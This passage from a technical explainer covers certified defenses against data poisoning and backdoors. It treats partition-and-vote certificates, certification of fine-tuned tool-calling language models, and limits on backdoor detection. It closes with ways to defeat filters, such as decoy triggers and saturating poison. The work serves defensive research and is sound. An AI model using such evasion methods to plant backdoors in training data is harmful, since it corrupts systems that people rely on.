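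Suppose 25 networks classify a picture, and 17 vote for "truck", 6 for "frog" and 2 for "ship". Each network that the attacker switches from "truck" to "frog" narrows the gap by two votes. After five switches, "truck" still wins 12 to 11, but after six it loses 12 to 11. Adding or removing a training image affects at most one network, so the prediction is certain to survive five such changes. It is certain to survive only two altered images, because altering an image can move it to a different part of the training data and so affect two networks.

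In general, if $n_c$ networks vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction survives

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed samples, where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise.

The certified number can't exceed $k/2$, so a larger budget requires more networks, each with less data to learn from. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

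| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy with no attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the best of these results covers nine added images or four altered ones, while the backdoors in Qi and colleagues' main tests altered at least 150. The guarantee also makes the network much less accurate than an ordinary one, which was right 92% of the time in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

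The small budgets may reflect the task more than the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ samples to learn something, a dataset of $N$ samples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, and tasks that need few examples can have much larger certified budgets.

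### Certified budgets in 2026

Fine-tuning is such a task, because the model has already learned a great deal. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of AI agents calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate small language model on each part. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. A guarantee of this size is useful, since some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoors needed only 50 to 90 examples.

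The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running all 500 in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

The budgets were much smaller for preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. With 20 parts, the vote can't certify ten or more changes. At nine changes, the simplest version of the vote certified that the first token of the response would stay the same for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model.

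The same models did far better in an attack experiment. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack. In the case where a single model did worst, voting cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificate covers far less poisoning than this, so the only evidence of protection at 10% is a test against one static attack.

A proof can also certify a larger budget if it makes a less pessimistic assumption. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can change only labels. They calculated how many label changes each network could withstand, rather than assuming that one change controls its vote. On CIFAR-10, they certified some predictions of a single, unpartitioned model against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set. Levine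 and Feizi's method certified no predictions beyond 500 changes.

More partitioning sometimes weakened the guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 setup, ten models withstood a median of 219 label changes, while 1,000 models withstood 173. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they hold only if the images themselves are trustworthy.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of label changes that would flip a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They compute lower and upper bounds on that number instead of its exact value.

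### What a guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers only the kind of harm it is stated for. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate limits average error, which doesn't rule out a targeted attack, while Levine and Feizi's applies to individual inputs.

For text, Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between guaranteeing that the output won't change at all and guaranteeing that the model won't produce a particular harmful output. The first is stricter than most users need, because a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. The second requires someone to list the harmful outputs in advance, and ruling out one sentence that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia doesn't rule out every paraphrase. Neither covers a gradual shift in attitude, like the bias toward the United Kingdom described earlier, unless someone can express it as a list of forbidden outputs.

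The budget can restrict the kinds of changes an attacker makes as well as their size. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies robustness under combinations of four limits: how many training samples the attacker alters, how far their features move, how far their labels move, and how much the attacker changes the test input. This is more flexible than a single number, but it assumes the attacker can't add or delete samples, and someone posting documents online would be adding them.

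The deployed system may also differ from the one in the proof. Partition-and-vote needs each network to depend only on its own part of the data, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds before training. The code they started from rescaled images using statistics from the whole training set. One poisoned image could then have slightly affected every network, invalidating the guarantee, so they calculated the statistics separately for each part.

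A poison filter could cause the same problem if the defender fits it to the whole dataset before splitting, because one poisoned sample might change which clean samples the filter removes from many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends the method to networks of linked items, explicitly requires that no item affect which part another item goes into. Fine-tuning raises a similar issue, because all 500 of Ghitu and Wicker's models start from the same pretrained model. A backdoor already in that model could corrupt every vote, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

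Partition-and-vote can also protect against backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not be one of the patterns that already fool a model trained on clean data.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor can't be told apart from a natural feature. Their examples include triggers that nobody planted. Adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes models more likely to classify it as a deer, and adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify it as a tennis ball.

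They also planted a trigger that could have occurred naturally. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But a dataset could contain many cats in hats without any attacker. If an attacked dataset and an innocent one were identical, a detector that saw only the data would have to give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong about one of them.

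In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related result, that no detector can work against every possible attacker without some knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still work in specific settings. A defender may also know things that the samples don't reveal, such as who uploaded them and when, but relying on this information means assuming the attacker can't fake it.

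Every filter therefore depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify the ones behind several existing defenses. Their own filter assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favors the given label, on average, for examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

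$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

The reasoning is that an effective backdoor must change the model a lot with few examples. If a natural feature found in the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

To estimate strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack settings. The assumption held in seven. In the eighth, 5% of the data was poisoned, and a random half contained so much poison that adding more made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero, and the AUROC for identifying the poison was 0.609. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by checking how the models responded to different numbers of poisoned images, and a defender couldn't do that without knowing which images were poisoned.

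A theorem guarantees that the best solution to the filter's search problem is exactly the set of poisoned samples if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the strength estimates are accurate enough. Solving that problem exactly took several days even with commercial software, so in practice the filter uses a faster approximate search, which the theorem doesn't cover.

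### Attacking the assumption

A paper on a new detector should state its assumption precisely enough for others to try to break it. The adaptive test should then attack that assumption, as Veldanda and Garg did with older defenses.

| Assumption | Defense that relies on it | How an attack can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples have different internal features | Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE | Add correctly labeled images with the trigger |
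| The trigger is a small change to the image | Neural Cleanse | Use a large but natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Learning from poison doesn't help the model with clean samples | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Keep the correct labels on the poisoned images |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | The filter by Khaddaj and colleagues | Possibly plant a stronger decoy |

The third row shows that the choice of attack can change which filter scores higher. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier filter, did slightly better than the one by Khaddaj and colleagues against attacks that changed the labels. Against a clean-label attack with 10% poison, accuracy on images with the trigger was 71.3% after the earlier filter and 84.7% after the new one. A test that used only wrongly labeled poison would have ranked the earlier filter higher, even though its assumption is more fragile.

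All eight attacks in that comparison were static, so the new filter's assumption still needs to be tested against adaptive attacks. The filter usually removes the 10% of samples with the highest scores. A tester could plant a second trigger that is stronger than the real one and see whether the decoy samples use up that 10%. A tester could also add so much poison that each extra sample has almost no effect, as happened by accident in the eighth setting, and check whether a defender who doesn't know the poison rate could still choose a suitable subset size.
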